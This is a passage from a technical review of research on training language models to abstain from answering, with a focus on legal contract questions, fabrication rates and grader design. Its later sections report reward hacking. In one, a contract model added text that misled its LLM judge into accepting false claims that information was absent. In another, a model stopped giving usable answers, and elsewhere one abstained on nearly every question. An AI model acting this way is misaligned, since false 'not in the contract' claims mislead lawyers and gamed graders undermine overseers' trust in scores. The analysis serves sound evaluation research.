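| Version | Fabrication rate | False-abstention rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 90.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| The same model with five examples in the prompt | 40.8% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.1% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Abstain-R1 (fine-tuning, then RL) | 31.9% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
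| Trained without unanswerable questions | 95.6% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, RL cut the fabrication rate by 16 points, raised false abstentions by three points and slightly improved accuracy. But most of the improvement over the original model didn't require RL. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, more than halved the fabrication rate without any training. The original model's 90.6% fabrication rate may also be overstated, because the test counts an abstention only if the model writes "I don't know" in a special box.

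The last row shows the results of this recipe with no reward for abstaining. The model fabricated an answer to almost every unanswerable question, but it was ten points more accurate on the answerable ones and rarely abstained on them. If fewer than about 14% of a user's questions are unanswerable, this version gives more correct responses overall than Abstain-R1. A user who cares only about that total would reasonably prefer it.

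Liang and colleagues also varied the penalty for false abstentions. The second column gives the threshold from the formula above, for a model that is right 80% of the time and earns the full reward when it abstains correctly.

| Penalty | Chance of a missing answer above which abstaining pays | Fabrication rate | False-abstention rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 17.6% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
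| 0.5 | 57% | 36.1% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 31.9% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Introducing the penalty made the model answer more, as the rule predicts, and raised the fabrication rate. The rate fell by four points when the penalty was doubled, a drop that the rule doesn't explain and that could be due to chance.

The reward for explanations could be useful in contract review, where "the agreement has a cap on indemnities but none on general liability" helps a lawyer more than "I don't know". Abstain-R1 abstained and correctly named the missing information on 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Fine-tuning alone reached 37.0%, so it accounts for much of the gain.

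The model improved much less on unfamiliar questions. Liang and colleagues drew most of their test from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark they kept out of training, the fabrication rate fell only from 70.0% to 59.9%, while false abstentions rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. Contracts would be even less familiar, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to what a law firm could expect from a model trained this way.

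### Rewarding "I don't know" on answerable questions

Two other teams rewarded abstention without relying on unanswerable questions. They wanted the model to abstain when it would probably be wrong.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They used GRPO with eight answers per question. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost 1, and the reward for "I don't know" varied. Every question had a correct option, so every abstention is a false abstention and the study has no fabrication rate. The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

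| Reward for abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The results follow the threshold rule quite closely. The exam questions have four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold is also 25%, so abstaining never earns more on average than guessing. Neither model abstained at this setting.

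With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question. A model that is right about half the time and can't tell which half scores higher by abstaining on everything than by answering. Granite could tell to some extent, since with a reward of 0 it answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of them right. But with a reward of 0.3, answering only those 21 would have earned it just 0.03 or so more per question than abstaining on everything, so training gave it little incentive to keep answering selectively.

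Before training, Qwen3 answered 65% of the questions correctly and 27% wrongly, and abstained on 7%. After training with a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but 17 fewer right ones too. Jha and colleagues describe this setting as an effective way to reduce hallucination, but it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

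In a second experiment, Granite solved mathematics problems without answer options. RL alone raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it never learned to abstain. Before training, it had abstained on 0.03% of the problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention, leaving almost none for GRPO to reinforce.

Jha and colleagues then added supervised fine-tuning before RL, replacing the answers to a random 30% of the training questions with "I don't know". After both stages, Granite gave 35% right answers and 26% wrong ones, and abstained on 39%. They compare this with the untrained model, which was wrong 54% of the time, and conclude that wrong answers halved while accuracy fell by about ten points. Compared with RL alone, however, wrong answers fell by only eight points while right answers fell by 31. The two runs used different rewards for abstaining, so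 this comparison isn't exact either, but it suggests that the method loses much more accuracy for each wrong answer it avoids.

### A reward that depends on the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for every question, but a model should abstain more readily on questions it usually gets wrong. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, therefore set a separate reward for each question when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia. They first measured *s*, the share of attempts at each question that an ordinarily trained version of the model got right. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a basic reward of 1 − *s*<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor.

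For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, answering earns an average reward of 0.30. Abstaining earns 0.70 when γ = 1, but only 0.21 when γ = 0.2. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns more than answering only on questions that the model gets right less than about a quarter of the time. The program also lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains too little.

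The table shows average results on three sets of questions that require several searches. In each case, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 example searches. An LLM judge decided which answers were correct.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
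| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

With the reward set per question and γ = 0.2, the model gave 16 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right answers per hundred questions than with no reward for abstaining. This trade-off is far better than Qwen3's on the medical questions. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers but also removed six right ones. At more cautious settings, varying the reward by question has almost no advantage over a fixed reward.

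Without the example searches, a fixed reward of just 0.05 led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions, although by the threshold rule it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, because abstaining is easier than searching. The division by the standard deviation probably contributed, because an untrained search model fails on most questions, and in a group with no correct answers, an abstention worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 1.

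Zhang and colleagues also added unanswerable questions to the training data, as Shi's team had done, and found the effect unpredictable. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model without the example searches abstained on 52% of the test questions, while a model with them abstained on fewer than 2%. They interpret the second result as stubborn overconfidence. However, the test questions are answerable, so a low abstention rate on them is partly desirable, and the study has no separate fabrication rate for unanswerable questions. The second model may also have abstained too rarely during training for GRPO to reinforce abstention.

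### What each reward pays for

RL weakened abstention in some of these experiments and strengthened it in others because the rewards paid for different things.

| Training | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstains, answer exists | Abstains, no answer exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, as tested by Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | not in training |
| Shi and colleagues, 10% unanswerable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
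| Liang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 | −1 | −0.5 to 0.3 | not in training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | depends on the question | not in training |

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from two studies that trained the same model with and without unanswerable questions. In both, the fabrication rate was above 95% without these questions and about a third or less with them, except for the smallest model in the mathematics study. The RL method stayed the same, so RL itself can't be the reason models stop abstaining.

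The rewards in the last two rows, unlike those in the two above, teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. A lawyer needs it to abstain when the document doesn't contain the answer. For example, a model trained on its own past mistakes might abstain on a long indemnity clause that is hard to interpret, then confidently report a liability cap that the contract doesn't contain, because questions about caps are usually easy. Training on documents that lack the clause addresses this problem directly.

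CUAD would supply such documents, but a developer couldn't use its questions in their original proportions. About 70% of them concern a clause that the contract lacks. For a model that is right 80% of the time, that exceeds both the 44% threshold and the 64% threshold that applies when a false abstention is penalized by a full point. Under either reward, a model that hadn't yet learned to find clauses would earn more by declaring every clause absent, so the developer would have to include more questions that the contract answers.

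## A model trained by reinforcement learning on a law firm's contracts

Experiments on mathematics and general knowledge show that RL can teach a model to abstain, but not whether this works on contracts. The most direct evidence comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and custom AI systems to businesses. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model the company trained with RL fabricated answers to 21% of unanswerable questions about contracts, compared with 49% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 95% for a model trained by imitation.

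These results come from a blog post that gives few details of the method. It omits some important numbers, though simple arithmetic narrows down several of them.

### The contracts and the questions

Scale AI ran the experiment with a global law firm that it doesn't name. Practising lawyers annotated and checked about 4,000 question-answer pairs on 30 real contracts of 20 to 100 pages. One question asks for the names of the documents reviewed in preparing the agreement and of any exhibits attached to it. A lawyer could ask that about almost any contract, and some contracts wouldn't contain an answer.

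The model searches the contract in several steps before it answers, rather than receiving the contract in its input. At each step it chooses one of three retrieval tools: page selection, text search or semantic search (search by similarity of meaning). To find a liability cap, for example, it might search for the word "liability", open a page where the word appears, and then look for similar passages elsewhere.

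Before training, the team removed about 500 questions with missing data, wrong labels or answers on which the lawyers disagreed, which left 2,750 training questions. They found the faulty questions by having GPT-4o validate the set and by applying a "model-consistency filter", which they don't describe further. If the 4,000 pairs include both training and test questions, about 750 remained for the test.

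The filter seems to have helped. When the team put the 500 questions back and trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, its accuracy after 1,000 training steps was 5% lower. However, their chart labels this "training accuracy". If that means accuracy on the training questions, part of the drop may come from the bad questions, on which even a good model would score poorly.

Filtering may also have made the task easier than the firm's real work. Ravichander and colleagues found that legal experts often disagree about whether a privacy policy answers a question, and where. By removing questions on which lawyers disagreed, Scale AI may have removed many of the questions where it is hardest to tell whether the contract gives an answer. Chan and colleagues don't state whether they filtered the test questions too.

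They also don't state whether the test questions concern the same 30 contracts as the training questions. If so, the RL-trained model could have learned in training that a certain agreement has no list of exhibits and used that to answer a similar test question, an advantage GPT-5 didn't have. Lyngkhoi and colleagues reduced this problem in their contract-search experiment by putting all questions that shared a passage of evidence on the same side of the train-test split.

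### Training and baselines

Chan and colleagues trained several Qwen3 models with GRPO. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1, received the question, the lawyers' reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers had the same meaning.

If the reference answer to an unanswerable question states that the contract doesn't contain the information, a correct abstention earns the same reward as a correct answer. A false abstention earns nothing, like any other wrong answer. However, a model learned to get rewards for false abstentions under the judge's first prompt, so the team had to replace that prompt.

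The team also dropped the KL penalty, which is commonly used in RL to limit how far a model moves from its original behaviour. Without it, training can change the model more, which may improve or harm it.

They compared the RL-trained models with three baselines:

1. GPT-5 with all three retrieval tools.
2. GPT-5 with the whole contract in its input (full context).
3. Qwen3 models fine-tuned on GPT-5's outputs for the same dataset.

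The third baseline uses "rejection-sampled distillation". In this form of SFT, a stronger model attempts the training questions, a program discards the attempts that fail a check, and the smaller model learns to imitate the rest. The check is usually agreement with the reference answer, though Chan and colleagues don't specify theirs.

### The reported results

| Model | Access to the contract | Correct abstentions | Fabrication rate |
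|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 trained with RL | Retrieval tools | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Full context | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3 trained with SFT | Not stated, probably retrieval tools | 5% | 95% |

If 5% of a firm's questions are unanswerable, at these rates the RL-trained model would give about 11 fabricated answers per thousand questions and GPT-5 about 25.

The best RL-trained model was also more accurate, at 83.6% against 79.6% for the best model without further training. RL raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 17 to 29 percentage points, about ten points more than SFT did. Even the 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 with full context. In a second experiment, for an insurance company, RL roughly doubled accuracy at writing database queries. The reward in that experiment came from running each query and comparing the results, so the team's wider claim that RL improves accuracy doesn't depend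 only on an LLM judge.

Chan and colleagues chart legal accuracy in two ways, once for answerable questions alone and once for both kinds together. Their summary doesn't link the headline figures to either chart. If the figures cover both kinds of question, and the 79.6% belongs to GPT-5 with full context, part of the four-point lead comes from better abstention:

Lead in accuracy = (1 − *u*) × lead on answerable questions + *u* × 28 points

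Here *u* is the share of unanswerable questions in the test, and 28 points is the difference between 79% and 51% correct abstention. At *u* = 5%, abstention accounts for 1.4 points of the four-point lead, and the RL-trained model leads by about 2.7 points on answerable questions. At *u* = 14%, abstention accounts for the whole lead. If the share were higher, GPT-5 would have to be more accurate on answerable questions.

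### Four setups for GPT-5

Chan and colleagues give several accuracy figures for GPT-5, and a reader could easily compare the wrong pair.

| GPT-5's accuracy | Setup |
|---|---|
| 79.6% | Best baseline without further training, probably GPT-5 with full context |
| 73% | Retrieval tools before the team added text search |
| 68% | Retrieval tools after the team added text search |
| 76%, then 73% | First judge prompt, then its replacement (tools not stated) |

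The RL-trained model's 83.6% is almost 16 points above GPT-5's 68%, but GPT-5 got that result with a set of tools that suited it badly. The post attributes the 79.6% only to "the best out-of-the-box baseline". This was probably GPT-5 with full context, because all the known figures for GPT-5 with tools are lower. If so, GPT-5 scored about 7 to 12 points higher when it read the whole contract than when it searched, as one would expect if searches sometimes miss the relevant clause.

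The same text-search tool raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 64% to 67%. With about 750 test questions, a three-point change could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's five-point fall is less likely to be due to chance, but it isn't conclusive either. Chan and colleagues conclude that improvements to tools often don't carry over between model families, and advise developers to tune them on the model they plan to train.

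This is sensible advice for building a product, but it makes the tools a poor basis for comparing models. In a version of the post on Scale AI's website, Chan, Kalmath and colleagues say that people and the company's own software tuned the tools to raise "the model's score on a fixed benchmark". GPT-5 with tools therefore worked in an environment that Scale AI had designed around another model. If the fixed benchmark overlapped with the final test, the tools may also have suited the test questions unusually well. The comparison with full context avoids the problem of an environment designed around another model, and it is the fairer of the two for accuracy.

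### The number of unanswerable questions

Chan and colleagues don't report how many unanswerable questions they tested. The table uses 95% confidence intervals to show how much that number matters. Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, given the number of questions.

| Unanswerable questions | RL-trained model (21%) | GPT-5, full context (49%) | Difference (28 points) |
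|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9–43% | 29–69% | −1 to 52 points |
| 50 | 12–34% | 36–62% | 9 to 44 points |
| 200 | 16–27% | 42–56% | 19 to 37 points |

If the test had 20 questions, the two models might be equally good at abstaining. With 50, the RL-trained model is very probably better, but its advantage could be small or very large. The 28-point difference would be a reliable estimate only with a few hundred questions. The SFT model's 95% rate is so much higher than the other two that chance can't explain the difference even with 20 questions.

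The percentages rule out the smallest tests. With 20 questions, each counts for five points, so a rate of 21% is impossible unless the team averaged several runs. If all three models answered the same questions once, the smallest number of questions that gives 21%, 49% and 95% after rounding is 39 (8, 19 and 37 fabrications). This is close to the 38 expected if 5% of 750 test questions were unanswerable. With 39 questions, the interval for the difference runs from 7 to 46 points. The actual number of questions may be much larger.

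These intervals are also too narrow because they treat every question as independent. With only 30 contracts, several unanswerable questions may concern the same agreement or the same kind of missing clause, and a model that correctly identifies one as unanswerable will probably identify the others.

### What the comparison with GPT-5 leaves out

Besides their training, the RL-trained model and GPT-5 differ in how they read the contract. The RL-trained model used tools to search it, while GPT-5 was given the full text. GPT-5's fabrication rate with the same tools would have helped to separate the effect of training from the effect of searching, but Chan and colleagues report only its accuracy in that setup.

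Searching could have raised or lowered GPT-5's rate. Preda found that GPT-5-mini fabricated clauses more than twice as often after repeated searches as after one. On the other hand, a long input can also increase fabrication. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on questions about synthetic documents. The lowest fabrication rate among the models was 1.19% with inputs of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and nearly three times as high at 128,000. At 200,000, every model tested exceeded 10%. A 100-page contract probably has 50,000 to 80,000 tokens, so input length may have contributed to GPT-5's 49%.

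A second missing figure is Qwen3's fabrication rate before any training, so readers can't tell how much RL reduced it. The table would fit an original rate of 90% of the unanswerable questions, which would mean that RL removed most of the fabrications and SFT changed little. It would also fit a rate of 25%, which would mean that RL had almost no effect and SFT made fabrication much more common.

Other studies don't settle the question, because untrained models vary widely in how often they fabricate answers. The original Qwen2.5 model in the study by Liang and colleagues fabricated answers to about 91% of unanswerable questions. In Roig's test, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had a fabrication rate of 20% to 24% with the shortest input, depending on the server. GLM 4.5, from another developer, stayed below 2%.

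The method in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) makes these figures unusually clean, though they come from artificial text. A program first fills a database with facts, including which clauses each document contains and which it lacks, then writes leases and other documents from templates. Some questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere, and others are about details that a particular document leaves out. Because the database already holds the right response, the test needs neither lawyers nor an LLM judge. Scale AI could have run its untrained, SFT and RL models on such a test alongside the law firm's questions.

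Third, Chan and colleagues don't report how often the trained model abstains when the contract does contain the answer. If their figure of 83.6% accuracy on answerable questions is for the same model, it wrongly abstains on at most 16.4% of them.

The limit is slightly lower if the 83.6% also covers unanswerable questions:

Highest possible false-abstention rate = (16.4% − *u* × 21%) ÷ (1 − *u*)

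This gives 16.2% when 5% of the questions are unanswerable and 15.3% when 20% are. Both calculations assume that the accuracy and fabrication figures come from the same model, which Chan and colleagues don't confirm. They trained several Qwen3 models and identify the one in the fabrication table only as "Our RL-Tuned Model". The limit also depends on the judge marking false abstentions as wrong.

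The published figures are consistent with a false-abstention rate of zero or one as high as that limit, so the model could be very helpful or rather annoying. Out of a thousand questions, 50 of them unanswerable, the model would correctly abstain on about 40. At the highest possible false-abstention rate, it would also abstain on about 154 questions that the contract answers. Only about one in five of its "the contract does not say" replies would then be true, and a lawyer would soon stop trusting them. If the model never falsely abstained, all of these replies would be true.

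The abstention rate was 79% on the unanswerable questions and at most 16% on the others. If both figures describe the same model, they show that it learned something about the contracts, because a model that abstained at random would abstain equally often on both kinds of question.

### Why RL may have worked better than imitation

Chan and colleagues suggest that the SFT model did badly because only 5% of its training data was unanswerable. But the RL-trained model learned from what they call "the same skewed data", so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The reasons below are interpretation, since the team ran no experiment to separate them.

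The SFT model may have learned from fewer unanswerable examples than the RL-trained model. About 138 of the 2,750 training questions were unanswerable, if the 5% refers to that set. GPT-5 produced the SFT examples, and with full context it fabricated answers to about half of the unanswerable test questions. If it attempted each training question once and did equally well, checking its answers against the reference answers would have left about 70 correct abstentions for SFT, while RL could use all 138 questions. More attempts per question would narrow the gap, and the 5% may already account for it.

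SFT also gives a model no feedback on its own wrong answers. Nearly every example it imitates is some searches followed by a definite answer, so it may learn to always give one after searching. GRPO instead compares the model's attempts at the same question, so it can reward a correct report that a contract has no exhibit list over an attempt that invents one. Even a small share of unanswerable questions can teach this distinction, as long as the model sometimes abstains on them.

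Judging from this condition, the original Qwen3 model, which is the missing starting point, probably already abstained on a fair number of these questions. If so, SFT may have suppressed a tendency to abstain that RL strengthened. The tendency could also have come from rewards for false abstentions under the first judge prompt, if the team continued training from one of those earlier models.

Neither explanation implies that SFT must fail. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir used ordinary supervised training to make Qwen3-8B much better at recognising when the correct holding was missing. Liang and colleagues used about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in their SFT data to avoid biasing the model before RL, and SFT alone roughly halved its fabrication rate. A better-balanced set of examples might have had a similar effect on Scale AI's model.

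The design of the training examples also matters. Lyngkhoi and colleagues compared several kinds of SFT on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using a larger model's work on CUAD contracts as the examples.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 34.1% | 29.4% |
| Answers only | 38.2% | 24.1% | 28.5% |
| Answers with reasoning | 45.1% | 42.0% | 36.5% |
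| Full search records | 39.4% | 58.2% | 41.0% |
| Full search records, without training on the retrieved text | 48.5% | 52.6% | 45.8% |

In the last version, the small model could read the retrieved contract text but didn't learn to reproduce it. This made it more selective, and its precision was nine points higher than when it imitated everything. The experiment didn't test abstention, but the four kinds of SFT differed by up to 17 points in how often the first answer was right. Scale AI describes only one kind, so its comparison can't show that RL is better than SFT done well.

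The RL result is also more surprising than the post suggests. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* made 10% of its training problems unanswerable, twice Scale AI's share, and one of its four models still hardly learned to abstain. Scale AI's model may have learned from fewer examples because a missing clause is easier to notice than a missing fact in a mathematics problem, or because the test closely resembled the training data. A test on contracts from another firm would help distinguish these explanations.

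### Scale AI's interest and the search for confirmation

Scale AI sells the services it recommends on the basis of its experiment. In the version on the company's website, Chan and colleagues call data quality and stable training "Scale's unique advantage" and end by inviting businesses to contact the company about training models on their data. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it gives the team a reason to emphasise the most favourable comparisons, and the omitted figures are ones a buyer would want.

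Scale AI's earlier claims are similarly hard to check. In *Training the Next Generation of Enterprise Agents*, Jenks and Denton (2025) reported accuracy gains of up to 31% with RL and 12% with SFT on an internal benchmark, but they didn't give the questions or the size of the test. In another post, Scale AI says that a small Qwen3 model trained with RL beat GPT-4.1 at predicting the outcomes of legal cases, by 79.49% to 76.92%. The test set had 41 cases, but the percentages match 31 and 30 correct predictions out of 39, a difference of one case.

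Scale AI doesn't appear to have followed the contract experiment with a full paper, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated it. The post doesn't include the contracts, questions or trained models, so other researchers can't rerun the test. The closest public equivalent, by Lyngkhoi and colleagues, supports the claim that reinforcement learning can improve contract search, but it didn't include unanswerable questions.

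*Autodata* (2026) also independently supports the claim that a small model can overtake a much larger one on legal tasks. RL raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on the legal part of PRBench, a test graded against lists of criteria, from 0.329 to 0.482. An untrained Qwen model with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 0.446. The small model also led under a different grader, by 0.436 to 0.402. When trained on another set of questions, however, it stayed slightly behind the larger model. None of these scores measures how often a model answers an unanswerable question.

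RL-trained legal models don't always make fewer errors than general ones. *LRAS* (2026) describes legal search models trained partly with RL. *LexAgentHallu* tested three of them, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and found at least one hallucination in 91% to 92% of runs, compared with 89% to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 91% to 92% for GPT-5.4. The legal models did nearly as well as these two despite their small size. The benchmark's questions concern Chinese law, and the researchers selected many of them because other models repeatedly failed them, so the high rates don't describe everyday use. The benchmark also doesn't focus on unanswerable questions.

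*Thomson*, a recent paper from Thomson Reuters, which also sells legal software, compares a model trained for legal work with frontier models. Chen, Parker and colleagues gave a large Qwen3.5 model several further stages of training, including RL. Its score for understanding contracts rose from 68.4% to 71.0%, still below Claude Opus 4.8 (74.4%) and Kimi K3 (77.2%). Its score for document processing rose from 74.1% to 79.7%, slightly above Opus 4.8 (78.9%). These scores measure general performance rather than fabrication, and they don't separate the effect of RL from that of the other training. They do suggest that further training on legal work doesn't guarantee better results on contracts than current general models achieve.

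GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. On ContractNLI, Zhang and colleagues measured fabrication rates of about 20% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-6 Astra. ContractNLI uses shorter agreements and fixed statements, so these rates aren't comparable with the 21% for Scale AI's model. A law firm choosing a system now would have to test a current general model and an RL-trained one on its own unanswerable questions, and also count both models' false abstentions.

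## Training runs that taught legal models to avoid answering

Two legal models learned in training to avoid answering questions, and either could look safe to someone who saw only its fabrication rate. One was an earlier version of Scale AI's contract model, which learned to earn reward by claiming that contracts lacked information they contained. The later version fabricated answers to 21% of unanswerable questions. In a separate experiment, RL led another legal model to stop giving usable answers to almost nine in ten questions.

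### A false claim that the judge accepted

Scale AI's judge compared each answer with the lawyers' reference answer but did not see the contract. For unanswerable questions, it had to accept "the contract does not say" as correct. The model learned to add text to its answers that led the judge to treat answerable questions as unanswerable. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model should only assess changes the model's behavior. In one example from Chan and colleagues, the lawyers had listed five items, but the model replied that the contract named no such documents.

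The team wrote a new judge prompt with safeguards against this trick and limits on length, and compared scores under the two prompts.

| Model | Original judge | Corrected judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, training step 100 | 71% | 56% | 15 points |
| Qwen 4B, training step 300 | 90% | 32% | 58 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 64% | 1 point |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 73% | 3 points |

Between steps 100 and 300, Qwen's score rose by 19 points under the original judge and fell by 24 under the corrected one. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

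GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had not trained against this judge, so they had not been rewarded for producing the text it misjudged. Their scores fell only slightly under the new prompt, which suggests that it is only slightly stricter with ordinary answers. If that strictness lowers every model's score by about three points, the misjudged text accounts for roughly 12 points of Qwen's gap at step 100 and 55 at step 300.

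The 32% is only an estimate of Qwen's real accuracy. The new length limits may have hurt Qwen more than the other models if its answers had grown longer, and Chan and colleagues report no human check of the new scores. They also omit Qwen's score before training from this comparison, so its real accuracy may already have fallen by step 100.

### Why a small flaw in the judge was enough

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it reinforces the trick most on hard questions, where one accepted false claim gets a higher reward than several honest but wrong answers. On an easy question, the false claim gets the same reward as a correct answer and requires no search of the contract. A model that is right 56% of the time gets an average reward of 0.56 per question by answering honestly, but 1 by using a trick that always works.

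*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error a judge makes matters more than how often it makes one. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another, a flawed checker rewarded wrong answers that contained a particular word, and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. The model could learn to use the word but could not exploit random errors.

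A check of the judge before training can miss such a flaw. Scale AI's original judge scored answers from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 only one to three points higher than its replacement did, so it would have looked nearly sound.

The legal software company Harvey ran a careful check of this kind before training the open model GLM-5.1 with RL. According to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, GPT-5 Mini agreed with the shared verdicts of two stronger models on more than 97% of grading criteria. GPT-5 Mini then graded the final tests, in which the share of criteria met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%. Nothing suggests that the trained model exploited the grader, and Harvey compared examples of its work before and after training. But the 97% agreement was measured on work produced before training, so it doesn't establish the grader's accuracy on the trained model's output.

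### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

The second run used a deliberately poor reward. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine learning conference, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to produce text with the surface features of legal writing:

Reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The formula measures each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right.

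The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, on subjects such as hearsay and consumer contracts. The prompt required a yes-or-no answer on the last line of each response. Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 questions not used in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
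| Accuracy among usable answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell only because the model gave fewer usable answers. Before training, it gave 288 usable answers and got 160 right. After training, it gave 35 and got 23 right.

One question was about a clause that keeps the rest of a contract in force if a court strikes out one provision. Before training, the model answered "yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words that began by explaining the clause and never answered the question. Under this reward, a bare "yes" scores about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

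Sahoo and Shenk present a proof that never answering is an optimal response to such a reward. The result is weaker than it sounds because the proof assumes that the model can write equally long and ornate text with or without an answer at the end. A long response then earns the same reward whether or not it answers the question, so the reward discourages short answers but doesn't discourage including an answer in a long response.

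A limit on response length probably pushed the model toward not answering. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words of this kind of text, but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Since the answer had to come last, the limit often cut the response off before the model reached it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the collapse comes from this and how much from a learned reluctance to answer. Testing the trained model again with a higher limit would show how much each contributed.

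An earlier abstract by Sahoo and Shenk on the conference website makes stronger claims than the full paper. It describes the collapse as strategic and reports that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were implausible. The full paper drops that percentage and reports that all 12 case names found in a smaller test passed the plausibility check. The 89.3% probably came from counting responses without citations as failures, since the average plausibility score under that rule is 10.7%.

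### Whether the remaining answers improved

Accuracy among usable answers rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but this is weak evidence that the model had learned to answer only when it was likely to be right. With only 35 usable answers after training, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gain runs from about −7 to +27 points. In the smaller test, of 84 questions, accuracy among usable answers fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, though the trained model gave only five usable answers.

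Some of the gain also comes from which tasks the model still answered. Of its 35 answers, 18 came from just two of the 16 tasks, and the model had done better than average on both before training. If its accuracy on each task had stayed the same, the new mix of tasks alone would have raised its overall accuracy to 58.6%. That explains about three of the ten points gained, and the other seven equal two or three of the 35 answers. The model may also have finished within the limit mainly on the simpler questions in each task.

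A more direct comparison uses only the 35 questions that the trained model answered. The trained model got 23 of them right, including only four that the untrained model had not, so the untrained model must have got at least 19 right. The improvement on these questions is therefore at most four answers, and it would be zero or negative if the untrained model was also right on four or more of the 12 that the trained model got wrong. Both tests used random sampling, so a few answers could have changed without any training.

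### Why stalling is not abstention

An unfinished response, unlike a justified abstention, does not show the user whether the text contains the answer. A lawyer who reads "the agreement does not set a cap" can look for an amendment or negotiate a cap, but cannot act on 200 words about liability that reach no conclusion. In Sahoo and Shenk's test, every question had a correct answer, and the reward did not depend on whether evidence was missing.

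Scale AI's model falsely claimed that questions were unanswerable and earned the reward for a correct abstention. Such a claim could do more harm than stalling because a lawyer might believe it.

Graders need separate labels for these cases. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to legal questions into attempted, abstained and unusable. A response counts as abstained only if it declines to answer because the evidence is insufficient or unavailable. Incoherent or malformed text counts as unusable. If the stalling model behaved the same way on unanswerable questions, a grader that counted every response without an answer as an abstention would give the model a fabrication rate of only about 11%.

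### Checks that expose both failures

Four checks would have exposed both problems. The last row of the table is a prediction, since neither team ran that test.

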